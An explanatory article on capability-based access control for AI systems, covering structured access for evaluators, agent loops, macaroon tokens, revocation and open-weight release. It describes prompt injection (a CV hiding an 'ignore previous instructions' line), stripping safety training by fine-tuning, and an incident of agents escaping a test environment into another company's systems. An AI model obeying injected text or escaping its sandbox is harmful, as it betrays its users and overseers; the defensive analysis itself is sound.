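# Capability-based access control for AI systems and their components, and the limits of its assumptions about principals

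## The parts of an AI system and how access to them is controlled

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use a resource and what they may do with it. Most systems use an access list, which is stored with the resource and shows who may do what. In capability-based security, a program instead gets access by holding a capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The idea dates from the operating systems of the 1960s and 1970s and has two new uses in AI. Capabilities can give outside researchers access to parts of a model whose developer will not release the whole, and they can limit what AI models can reach when they operate other software.

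"Capability" has two conflicting meanings in this field. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object named on it. In AI writing it usually means something a model is able to do, such as helping with a cyberattack, as in the title of *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). "Ability" can replace it in the AI sense, so that "capability" refers only to the ticket.

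### The access matrix

The usual way to picture access is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave it a row for each "domain", roughly a running program together with its powers, and a column for each object that needs protecting. Each cell shows what that domain may do to that object. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use a small example with three users and three files on a Unix computer:

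| | Account file | Personal file | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | read | write | nothing |
| **Bob** | read | nothing | read |
| **Carol** | read | write | read |

The middle column shows that Alice and Carol may write to the personal file and that Bob has no access to it. Storing that column with the file creates an access list. Bob's row shows that he may read the account file and the message of the day, and storing that row with him as a bundle of tokens creates a list of capabilities.

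The table records access at a single moment, so two systems with identical tables can behave quite differently once people start changing the cells. Miller and colleagues therefore call it a myth that access lists and capabilities are two ways of recording the same information, even though both draw on the same nine cells. Lampson did supply rules for changing the cells, but people remembered the table instead. Under those rules, for instance, the owner of a file could add entries to its column, and a "copy flag" on an entry determined whether a domain could pass that right along.

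An access list points from a file to named users, so somebody has to keep the list of users up to date. This is manageable for employees but unworkable for running programs, which start and stop every second. Access-list systems therefore group programs under a few near-permanent principals, typically user accounts, so every program Alice starts acts as Alice. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the "unit of accountability". A capability points from a program to a file, so the file needs no list of names. One program can start another and give it a capability for a single file.

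So fixed principals are mainly a feature of access lists, and even access lists use them only for convenience. In Lampson's version, a list could hold unforgeable keys instead of user names, and these could have been used to identify individual programs. But he expected people to prefer attaching access to a person, a group or perhaps a program. Practice went that way, and Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running process as a separate subject.

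### What there is to give access to

A modern AI system is built around a model, whose weights are the numbers set during training. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a deployed system typically combines a core model with smaller models, other software and tools. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the parts into the model itself, materials for analysing its risks and materials for replicating it, and places releases on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Charnock and colleagues offer a finer breakdown, compiled from published evaluation reports, standards and research, and most of what follows is drawn from it.

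| Component | What access to it lets someone do |
|---|---|
| Query interface | Send the model text and read its replies. Some evaluators also get its written reasoning, or a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model rated each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so estimate its behaviour with fewer samples. |
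| Internal activations | Read the numbers the model computes between input and output, layer by layer. Fuller access allows changing them mid-computation. |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that its safety training hides. |
| Weights | Take a copy of the model and run, study or alter it without the developer. |
| Training data | Learn what the model learned from. Disclosure runs from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the dataset. |
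| Connected tools | Have the model search the web, read files or run commands. |

Some kinds of access include others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to a model's weights strictly above access to its probabilities, and that above plain querying, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities. They can also compute the activations and, if they have the hardware, fine-tune the model. Access to training data and tools falls outside this ranking. For example, having a model's weights does not give anyone access to the company mailbox that the deployed system can search.

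The lower levels of access are not fully secure either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders who could only query a model have extracted training data from it and trained imitations of it. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture, which is one reason developers restrict access to them.

A developer can offer access to activations or fine-tuning without releasing the weights by keeping the model on its own servers and providing a controlled interface to it. AI researchers call this structured access. Charnock and colleagues think that structured access, combined with legal and physical safeguards, can probably limit the risks of deeper access. They concede that some of the more ambitious privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or burdensome to use reliably at scale.

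### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer.

1. The surrounding software assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it is running on, and the user's request.
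2. It sends the prompt to the model, which produces text.
3. That text is either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
4. If it is a tool call, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the loop continues until the model produces a reply in place of a tool call.

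A single user request may set off hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces text, and ordinary software determines whether to execute the calls in that text. This matters for access control because the software can block a call.

The prompt combines the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of any file the agent has opened into one sequence of tokens. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, until it grows so long that the software replaces it with a condensed version. Codex attaches a role to each item (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), but the role only indicates how much weight the model should give the text and does not enforce any access restrictions.

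### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text into material the agent will read, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

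SQL injection is a similar-looking problem in older software, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate channel for instructions. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with rights from several sources that someone tricks into using one party's rights for another party's purpose.

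Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of prompt injections hidden in content. But attacks that arrive through content are still harder to stop than those typed directly into the chat. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks through tools and outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. An attacker who can plant text in many documents can also make many attempts.

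David C advises assuming that some prompt injections will succeed and asking what happens next. In the worst case, an attacker can do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow. The safeguards that matter are therefore those outside the model, in software that behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains.

### Two places to put a control

Access can be controlled at two separate points, and Codex has both. The first is between people and the model. Codex sends each request to the model with an authorization header, a credential that the server can check before it runs anything. The familiar questions at this point are which customers, researchers and auditors may query the model and whether they may also see its activations.

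A second control sits between the model and its tools. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that a command can use. Codex also describes these limits in the prompt, but the prompt can only influence the model, whereas the sandbox restricts the command even when something has misled the model. The sandbox does not cover tools that the user connects from elsewhere, and Bolin notes that those tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

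Restricting who can use an AI system does not restrict what the system does with its own access, or vice versa. A company can vet every customer carefully and still deploy an agent that will follow emailed instructions to send a customer's files to the email's sender.

### An outside evaluator

Suppose a developer asks an outside evaluator to test a new model for dishonesty before release. The evaluator has 30 days to query one fixed version of the model and read its activations, but cannot fine-tune it or get its weights or training data. The evaluator's staff run an agent that writes thousands of questions, sends them to the model and stores the replies and activations. This agent hands the analysis to a second agent, which needs to read the stored activations but not to query the model.

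The 30 days are generous by current standards but realistic. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. Keeping the version fixed matters because a model can change a good deal in the weeks before release. For ways to grant access, Charnock and colleagues look to other industries, where auditors get temporary accounts that expire automatically and are limited to what their role requires.

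Access can be much more limited than this, even when the stakes are high. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

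To detect lies, an evaluator needs some of a model's activations. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to tell lies from honest replies in four language models, and varied the information each detector received. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With 3,000 sample conversations but only text and output probabilities, the average score was 0.90. With 100 conversations and the activations of only the layer nearest the output, it was 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although one model, Mistral, kept gaining from deeper layers.

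However, even with full access and all the data, the detectors averaged only 0.67 on new kinds of lie, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on. On one new kind, more access made them worse. The evaluator therefore has a strong case for access to one layer and a much weaker case for access to all of them, which supports using grants that can be limited to a single layer.

An access matrix drawn for this arrangement on the first day would have a row for the evaluator but none for the second agent, which does not exist yet. The first agent will start it next week, or will start fifty such agents. If the developer keeps an access list with the evaluator's account on it, all of these agents may run under that account with all its permissions. With capabilities, the first agent could give the second a token that grants access only to the stored activations. The first agent also reads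 replies from a model under investigation for dishonesty, and any of those replies could contain an injected instruction.

Some people see access mainly as a choice of what to release, some want to give people and agents narrow tokens that the grantor can revoke, and others put their trust in traceable identities or in controls on conduct. They part on five questions:

1. Is there a lasting principal for an access rule to name, when agents can start, copy themselves and stop within minutes?
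2. Can a model that reads text from several parties keep their authority apart?
3. Does giving the second agent a narrower token also narrow what it can bring about, if other programs will act on its requests?
4. Does a model divide into parts that a developer can grant separately, or does access to one part give away the others?
5. When the 30 days are up, does withdrawing access take anything back from an evaluator who has already read the activations and kept the results?

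## How capabilities are made, narrowed, passed on and withdrawn

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in its security sense in 1966, when they designed the core of an operating system for computers that many people would share. *Early Capability Architectures* notes that a few earlier machines addressed memory in a similar way.

Dennis and Van Horn gave each computation a capability list, or C-list. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory or an input device, and recorded whether the computation could read, write to or execute it. Programs never handled the entries directly. A program identified an entry by its number, and the trusted core of the operating system looked it up and checked the request against it. If the entry didn't exist, or the program tried to write through a read-only one, the system suspended the program and alerted the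 computation that had set it up.

A parent computation could start a child and fill in the child's capability list by copying entries from its own, with the same rights or fewer. The parent could later erase entries from the child's list. Dennis and Van Horn mainly had debugging in mind. A programmer's tools could run a faulty program with access to only a few blocks of memory, so it could not damage the programmer's other work.

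### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known argument for capabilities came from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls his account of it "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

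That directory also contained BILL, the company's billing records. One customer learned the name and entered it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The obvious repairs all fail. The compiler could refuse to write to other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmer wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and staff would have to update the compiler whenever they added one. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became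 wrong when somebody elsewhere granted the licence.

Tymshare tried a new system call that let a program choose which of its two sources of authority to use, its own licence or the customer's permissions. This worked for the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two sources, and the system also protected things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

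Retellings often simplify the story. In Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), for example, the compiler keeps the billing records itself. Hardy's compiler had no need to use the bills and could reach them only because its licence covered a whole directory. Limiting the licence to STAT would have protected the bills but not fixed the fault, because a customer could still have typed "STAT" and destroyed the statistics.

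With capabilities, staff would give the compiler a capability for STAT when they installed it, and each customer would give it one for the output file when running it. The compiler would write statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. A customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Typing the file's name would not help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. The compiler needs no list of forbidden files and makes no checks, but it must still use each capability for its proper purpose.

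The licence was an example of ambient authority, which takes effect without the program selecting it. When the compiler asked to open a file, the system checked whether any of the compiler's permissions allowed it. Ordinary computers still work this way most of the time. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names, so it has to be able to open any file its user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two open connections, known as file descriptors. `cat` needs no other access, but on current systems it still runs with all of its user's access.

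### Making a capability unforgeable

Hardy's solution works only if customers cannot make up a capability for BILL themselves. There are three main ways to prevent this.

The operating system can store capabilities where programs cannot write, as Dennis and Van Horn's design did. A program can supply any number, but the number only selects from entries already in that program's own list. This gives strong protection on one computer, but it was slow in early machines because each use of memory had to go through the list, according to LWN's account of the first capability hardware.

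A programming language can do the same job within a single program. Most modern languages represent data as objects that refer to one another, and a reference can serve as a capability if a program cannot forge it. C++ doesn't qualify because a programmer can turn any integer into a pointer to memory. Habitat Chronicles correctly counts references in Java and Smalltalk as unforgeable, but Miller and Shapiro still exclude both languages because each has global variables that any part of a program can change. Two parts can communicate through these variables even if neither has a reference to the other. Capability languages such as E prevent this.

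The third way is to make the token hard to guess or fake. It might be a long random number, like the web link to an "unlisted" document, or a cryptographically signed statement. Of the three, only this one works between computers that do not trust each other's operating systems. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, did not consider passwords inside a computer a complete solution, because a program could guess one. He conceded that a truly unforgeable key would only reduce the risk from negligible to zero, but thought its real value was that it let designers reason about the system with complete confidence.

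Each approach loses something if a capability is only a string that anyone can copy. An operating system can no longer detect when one program gives another access, because the string can travel inside ordinary data. In a programming language, one program could print a reference and another could read and use it, even though nothing connected them. A cryptographic token is already a string, so although it is hard to forge, an eavesdropper who sees it can use it as well as its owner can. A token pasted into an AI agent's prompt has the same weakness, because the prompt is ordinary text and the model can copy the token into any message it writes.

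### Narrowing a token with macaroons

Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation. This is simple within one computer: the system copies the capability's entry and removes some of the rights, or a programmer writes a small object that accepts requests to read a file and has no function for writing to it. Capabilities represented as strings are harder to narrow, because whoever receives one can edit it.

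*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens, called macaroons, that solve this problem using keyed hashes. A keyed hash, written here as H(key, message), turns a key and a message into a short code. Only someone with the key can compute the code, and the code does not reveal the key.

Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks. The service has a secret root key K. To issue a token, it picks a random number n and computes a signature from K and n. Adding a restriction, which they call a caveat, produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key.

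| Token | Signature | What the token permits |
|---|---|---|
| As issued | s₀ = H(K, n) | Any operation on any chunk |
| With one caveat | s₁ = H(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500") | Any operation on those chunks |
| With two caveats | s₂ = H(s₁, "read only") | Reading those chunks |

A token consists of n, the caveats in readable form, and only the last signature. Someone who holds a token with one caveat and signature s₁ can add a second caveat, "read only", by computing s₂ from s₁, without contacting the service. They then pass on n, both caveats and s₂, and keep s₁ to themselves.

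A recipient who wants to write to the chunks can delete "read only" from the list, but the token then needs the signature s₁, which the recipient cannot compute from s₂. Deleting "chunks 100 to 500" and keeping "read only" would require H(s₀, "read only"), which the recipient cannot compute without s₀. Changing 500 to 900 fails for the same reason. The recipient can compute signatures only for longer lists that begin with the two existing caveats.

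A holder also cannot widen a token's permissions by adding a more generous caveat. When a request arrives, the service uses n to find K, recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with the signature on the token. It then checks the request against every caveat, and all of them must hold. A token limited to chunks 100 to 500 therefore keeps that limit even if a later caveat allows chunks 1 to 1,000. Expiry dates follow the same rule, so the earliest one on the token applies (Madden, 2024).

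A caveat can also require proof from a third party. Suppose a web forum has a token for the storage service and passes read access to a user called Bob, on condition that he has logged in with a separate login service. The forum generates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The login service can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition "the user is Bob", and the storage service can decrypt the other. Once Bob has logged in, the login service uses the key to issue a second, short-lived macaroon as proof. Bob's software presents both macaroons to the storage service, which recovers the key from its own copy and checks the proof. The storage service doesn't need a relationship with the login service and doesn't receive Bob's name.

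The main drawback of macaroons is that only the service that issued one can verify it. Verification needs the root key, and anyone with the root key could rewrite the caveats. Public-key signatures would let anyone verify a token, but they are much slower. On the computer Birgisson and colleagues used, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458 microseconds. Creating a new pair of RSA keys, which a public-key version would need for each delegation, took 54,000 microseconds. Macaroons also have no agreed standard, which Madden lists among the reasons not to use them.

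Many web tokens are random strings with no structure. In the mailing-list discussion *Comparing capability systems*, Karp (2026) says that the holder of such a token narrows it by exchanging it for a weaker one, whereas the holder of a macaroon or a signed certificate can narrow it offline. An evaluator's agent that starts fifty others would have to ask the model's developer for fifty weaker random-string tokens, but it could make fifty weaker macaroons or certificates itself.

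### Passing a capability on

In the object-capability systems that Miller and Shapiro describe, every program is also an object that others need a capability to reach. To give a second agent access to some stored activations, the first agent needs a capability for the store and another for the second agent. The first agent then sends the second a message containing the capability for the store. If the first agent has no capability for an outside server, it cannot send that server anything, including any capabilities the agent holds.

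The only other ways a program can get capabilities are by creating a new object or by receiving them from its creator when it starts. Miller and Shapiro sum up the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of capabilities links one group of programs to another, none can appear later unless somebody outside both groups introduces them. An administrator can therefore establish that a program is isolated by looking at which capabilities exist, without reading the program's code.

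The argument fails if the boundaries between programs fail anywhere, for example because a language feature lets one program read another's memory. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, such as one program signaling to another by slowing the computer down. Redell had pointed out that covert channels are less dangerous for capabilities than for data. A program can leak the bits of a capability this way, but on a system that keeps capabilities separate from data, the bits give the recipient no access. Macaroons and web tokens lack this protection, because anyone who receives the bits can use them.

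### Withdrawing access with a forwarder

Removing a name from an access list ends that person's access, but a capability can't be revoked as simply because the recipient may have copied it and given the copies to others.

Redell considered several ways to withdraw a capability that has been copied. The system could stop and search all of its memory for copies, which he thought impractical. The owner of a file could copy it and destroy the original, but that cuts off everybody. Capabilities could carry a mark that prevents copying, but programs pass capabilities to each other by copying them, so this would make them almost useless. Keeping a list of whose access to cancel also fails, because it doesn't distinguish between grants. If one program has received access to the same file from two others, withdrawing one grant should leave the other in place.

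He concluded that the grantor should keep its own capability and hand out a pointer to it. In his scheme this took five steps:

1. The grantor creates a tiny block of memory, called a link.
2. It makes an "indirect" capability for the link. Whenever a program uses this, the system goes on to whatever capability the link contains. The program itself can neither read nor change the link.
3. The grantor puts a copy of its own capability for the resource into the link.
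4. It reduces the rights in that copy to the ones the recipient should have.
5. It gives the recipient the indirect capability.

The grantor can repeat step 4 at any time to narrow the access further, or destroy the link to end it. The grantor keeps its own access because it still has the original capability.

The scheme also lets a grantor revoke access from people and programs the grantor doesn't know about. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator's first agent access to stored activations through a link, and that agent passes the access on to a second agent. The first agent had only the indirect capability, so it could pass on only that. When the developer destroys the link on day 30, both agents lose access, and so does anyone else they gave it to.

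The first agent could instead put a link of its own between itself and the second. It could then cut off the second agent at any time, while the developer could still cut off both. The second agent would have only the rights that both links allow. If the developer's link permits reading and writing but the first agent's permits only reading, the second agent can only read.

Miller and colleagues describe the same idea using two objects. The grantor gives away one, which forwards every message to the resource, and keeps the other, which can turn the forwarding off. This version needs no special support from the operating system as long as programs interact only by sending messages that a forwarder can relay.

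Redell worried that forwarding would mean creating huge numbers of tiny blocks and following a chain of them at every use, and he went on to design a version built into the system itself. The later operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay from following chains by storing where each one led. Karp sees a further difficulty with AI agents, which work out their approach as they go, so nobody knows in advance which intermediaries they will need. He adds that an agent might be able to write its own intermediaries.

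Macaroons can be revoked without a forwarder because their issuer checks every request. Birgisson and colleagues suggest very short lifetimes, a list of revoked tokens, or a caveat that requires fresh approval from a third party. A service that keeps its root keys in a database can revoke every token derived from a key by deleting that key's row.

### The case that capabilities cannot confine or be revoked

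Despite Redell's work, researchers kept saying for decades that capabilities could not be revoked and could not confine a program, meaning stop it from passing information or access to outsiders. Miller and colleagues traced much of the claim about confinement to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. The paper concerned a military rule that programs with low clearance must not read secret files, and programs with high clearance must not write to files that people with low clearance can read.

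Boebert imagined a capability system that hands out rights in line with this rule but still lets programs violate it. A low-clearance program has a capability to write to a low file, and stores that capability in the file. A high-clearance program, which may read low files, gets the capability from there. It can then read a secret file and write the contents to the low file, where anyone with low clearance can see them.

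The attack works only if a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems treat the two differently. The high-clearance program can have the right to read data from the low file without the right to fetch capabilities from it, which stops the attack at the second step. They note that such a system still meets Boebert's definition of an unmodified capability machine, and that researchers have formally verified that a system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the rule.

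Other critics made the same assumption. Li Gong wrote in 1989 that a capability is "just a bit string" and can therefore spread unnoticed. Paul Karger's 1988 thesis called confinement a fundamental problem for capability systems but also reported that KeyKOS had achieved it. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* describes mechanisms for both confinement and revocation in Hydra, a capability system at Carnegie Mellon University.

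Miller and colleagues concede that the critics were partly right about revocation, because nobody can take a capability away from its holder. After the grantor switches off a forwarder, the recipient still has a capability for it, but the forwarder no longer passes requests on.

"Capability Myths Demolished" argues that the two sides meant different things by "capability", and it distinguishes four models. The first two are the columns and rows of the access matrix. In the third, capabilities are like door keys that anyone can copy and give away. The fourth is the object-capability model. Four of the properties the paper uses to compare the models matter most here.

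| Property | Access lists | Rows of the matrix | Keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designation:** naming a resource always conveys the right to use it | No | Not specified | No | Yes |
| **No ambient authority:** a program must select the authority it uses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Composability:** a resource can itself hold capabilities | Not specified | Not specified | No | Yes |
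| **Delegation channels:** a program needs access to the recipient before it can pass anything on | Not specified | Not specified | No | Yes |

The first two rows explain Hardy's accident. His compiler received a name from one party and its authority from another, and it had no way to specify which authority to use. Keys would have let it select one, but a program that tries every key on the ring until one works can still be fooled. If naming a file and having the right to use it are inseparable, a program can't pair one party's name for a file with another party's authority. Composability makes forwarders possible, because a forwarder is a resource that holds a capability for another resource. Control over delegation channels makes confinement possible. The picture of capabilities as door keys leaves out both properties, so both objections are true within it.

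Miller and colleagues call the fourth model the "true" one because all the major capability systems they knew of followed it. That is a fair answer to critics of those systems, but it is less reassuring about the internet, where Birgisson and colleagues found that cloud services relied almost exclusively on tokens that work for whoever has them. These tokens are close to the key model. The confinement objection applies to them, since anyone who can send a message can send a token. The revocation objection mostly does not, because the issuing service receives each request and can refuse it.

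A service can limit the damage from copying by tying a token to something else. One of Birgisson and colleagues' caveats requires the holder to prove possession of a particular private key, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. But a holder that wants to share access can still share the private key as well, or make requests on somebody else's behalf.

### Where capabilities run today

Mainstream operating systems still rely on access lists, though Unix file descriptors come close to being capabilities. A program gets one for an open file and can pass it to another program, but ordinary Unix permissions control the channel between them. Linux uses the word "capabilities" for something different, a fixed set of flags based on a draft of the POSIX standard. These flags cannot refer to a particular file. One of them, for example, lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer.

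In Karp's discussion, Mark Miller, an author of both papers on the object-capability model, lists real capability systems, including seL4 and Capsicum among the operating systems. seL4 is a small operating-system core that draws heavily on KeyKOS and has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. By 2017, according to Habitat Chronicles, it was starting to be used in military avionics. Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, an existing Unix-like system, by letting a program give up its ambient authority and continue with only the file descriptors it has.

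CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. Each pointer carries limits on which memory it can reach and what it can do there, and a hidden tag marks it as genuine. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag and the pointer stops working. This design avoids the separate list that slowed early machines, but its basic form gives a program no direct way to take back a pointer it has passed on. The programming languages on Miller's list include E and HardenedJS, a restricted form of JavaScript.

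These systems offer their strongest guarantees within one computer, but AI agents often work across several. Karp belongs to a working group that is writing a specification for how people and agents can delegate permissions to one another between organisations. The group has chosen capabilities, but its specification has to work across networks, which rules out seL4, CHERI and languages that run only locally. Karp expects the group to settle on zcaps, a type of signed certificate that holders can narrow offline. Like any certificate, a zcap is a string that an agent can copy into a message.

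## The view that access is a choice of what to release

Every way of narrowing or withdrawing a capability depends on something that still receives the holder's requests, such as an operating system, a forwarder or the service that issued a token. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, alter it and give away copies without sending the developer any more requests. Many people in AI therefore treat access mainly as a decision about release, and think the choice to publish or withhold the weights matters more than any control a developer might add later.

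### A choice that nobody can reverse

Supporters of open weights regard the developer's loss of control as the main benefit. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, oppose open weights for the most advanced models but acknowledge their benefits: private use on local machines, adaptation to neglected languages and fields, reproducible research, independent audits, and less dependence on a few companies. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that people who host a model themselves can keep the same version indefinitely. An outside evaluator with the weights would not need a 30-day grant, because it could fix the version and read every layer's activations without permission.

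The case for withholding a model's weights is that a developer can publish them later but cannot take them back once they are public. It also cannot control downloaded copies in the ways that Toh and Jain list for a hosted model after release: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, cutting off customers, improving the safeguards and shutting the model down.

Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are published, because anyone who has them can remove it with further training. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues, who did something similar with only about a hundred examples. A safety evaluation of the original model therefore reveals little about altered versions, and nobody is required to test those versions before using them.

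This attack can also work on closed models. Zhan and colleagues removed the safety training from one through the fine-tuning interface its developer offered to customers. But the developer of a closed model may notice the attack and can then end the customer's access.

Publishing weights rules out later control, but whether that control is worth more than openness depends on how much harm an unguarded copy could do. Toh and Jain accept that for weak models the benefits of openness outweigh those of control. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, although it wanted the government to be able to monitor the risks and act if they grew. Companies still disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their frontier models closed, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights.

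### More than two options

Researchers who treat access as a choice of what to release have spent several years adding options between open and closed. Solaiman's 2023 gradient runs from fully closed to fully open systems, with staged release, hosted access, programming interfaces and downloadable weights in between. Each step toward openness gives up some control. According to Toh and Jain's summary, Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most advanced models. They proposed releasing such models in stages or only to approved applicants, which they thought would achieve many of the aims of open-sourcing.

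Solaiman and colleagues later argued that both sides had concentrated too much on release. A component is available if its developer has released it, but it is accessible only if people can actually use it. They divide accessibility into three parts:

- **Resourcing** is the computing power and money that people need to run or adapt a component.
- **Technical usability** is how much skill it takes, which depends on interfaces and other software.
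- **Utility** is whether the component suits the task, for instance whether a model handles the user's language.

A closed model can be far more accessible to a student than one anyone can download. In early 2025 anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at full precision took up to 12 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $300,000 before servers and electricity. Nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-4, but a customer could send it a million tokens of text for $10.

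Better access also helps people with bad intentions. Chat interfaces let people without technical training use a model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Bard to write malicious code. High running costs can deter some attackers, but they are a poor substitute for access control because a developer cannot raise them for one user or keep them from falling. Solaiman and colleagues mention small models, trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, that already ran on a personal computer.

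### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thinks this could not have controlled how people used DialoGPT, because users either got no text or found substitute code online and had full use of the model.

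He concludes from the case that partial disclosure works well for facts but badly for knowledge of how to do something. A hospital can share one part of a patient's record and keep the rest private. But know-how usually has both good and bad uses, and he argues that no "sweet spot" exists at which users know enough to do only the good things. The developer also cannot take information back if it turns out to be dangerous, and recipients can pass it on to people the developer would never have chosen.

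Shevlane's solution starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool they can use to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let others use the tool in limited ways, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building. Some biology laboratories already work this way. They screen each order for DNA and print it themselves, so the customer receives the DNA without operating the printer.

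This arrangement needs two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the system and for what. A developer that wants to prevent medical diagnosis, for example, could remove medical text from the training data or screen out users who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from escaping those limits by altering the model or building their own. The developer keeps the weights and training code secret, protects its servers against theft, and allows only approved changes through its interface. These controls are incomplete, since outsiders can train imitations on a model's replies, but they are much stronger than anything a developer can do once the weights are public.

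Shevlane also considers models that run on users' own devices with built-in protection against tampering. He prefers hosting because the developer can watch how people use the model and withdraw a feature that proves harmful.

### Who decides

A developer that hosts its model controls who can use it. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, June 2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

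Shevlane replies that structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because developers could hand the decisions to outside bodies or governments could regulate them. This addresses who writes the rules, but it does less for people who value open weights because they want to depend on nobody. The model still runs on the developer's servers, and somebody still has to approve their access.

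Toh and Jain develop the same reply in their proposal, MAIAM. National AI safety institutes, or an international standards body, would sort AI systems into three tiers. "AI for Learning" would have open weights and anonymous users. "AI for Exploration" would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as models become more able. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" would have no downloadable weights, and only vetted organisations could use it, with every use logged.

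The regulator would rate each system on four scales: its abilities, its autonomy, how serious mistakes would be in its field, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. It would then assign the system to the highest tier reached on any scale, so a company could not get a powerful system into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

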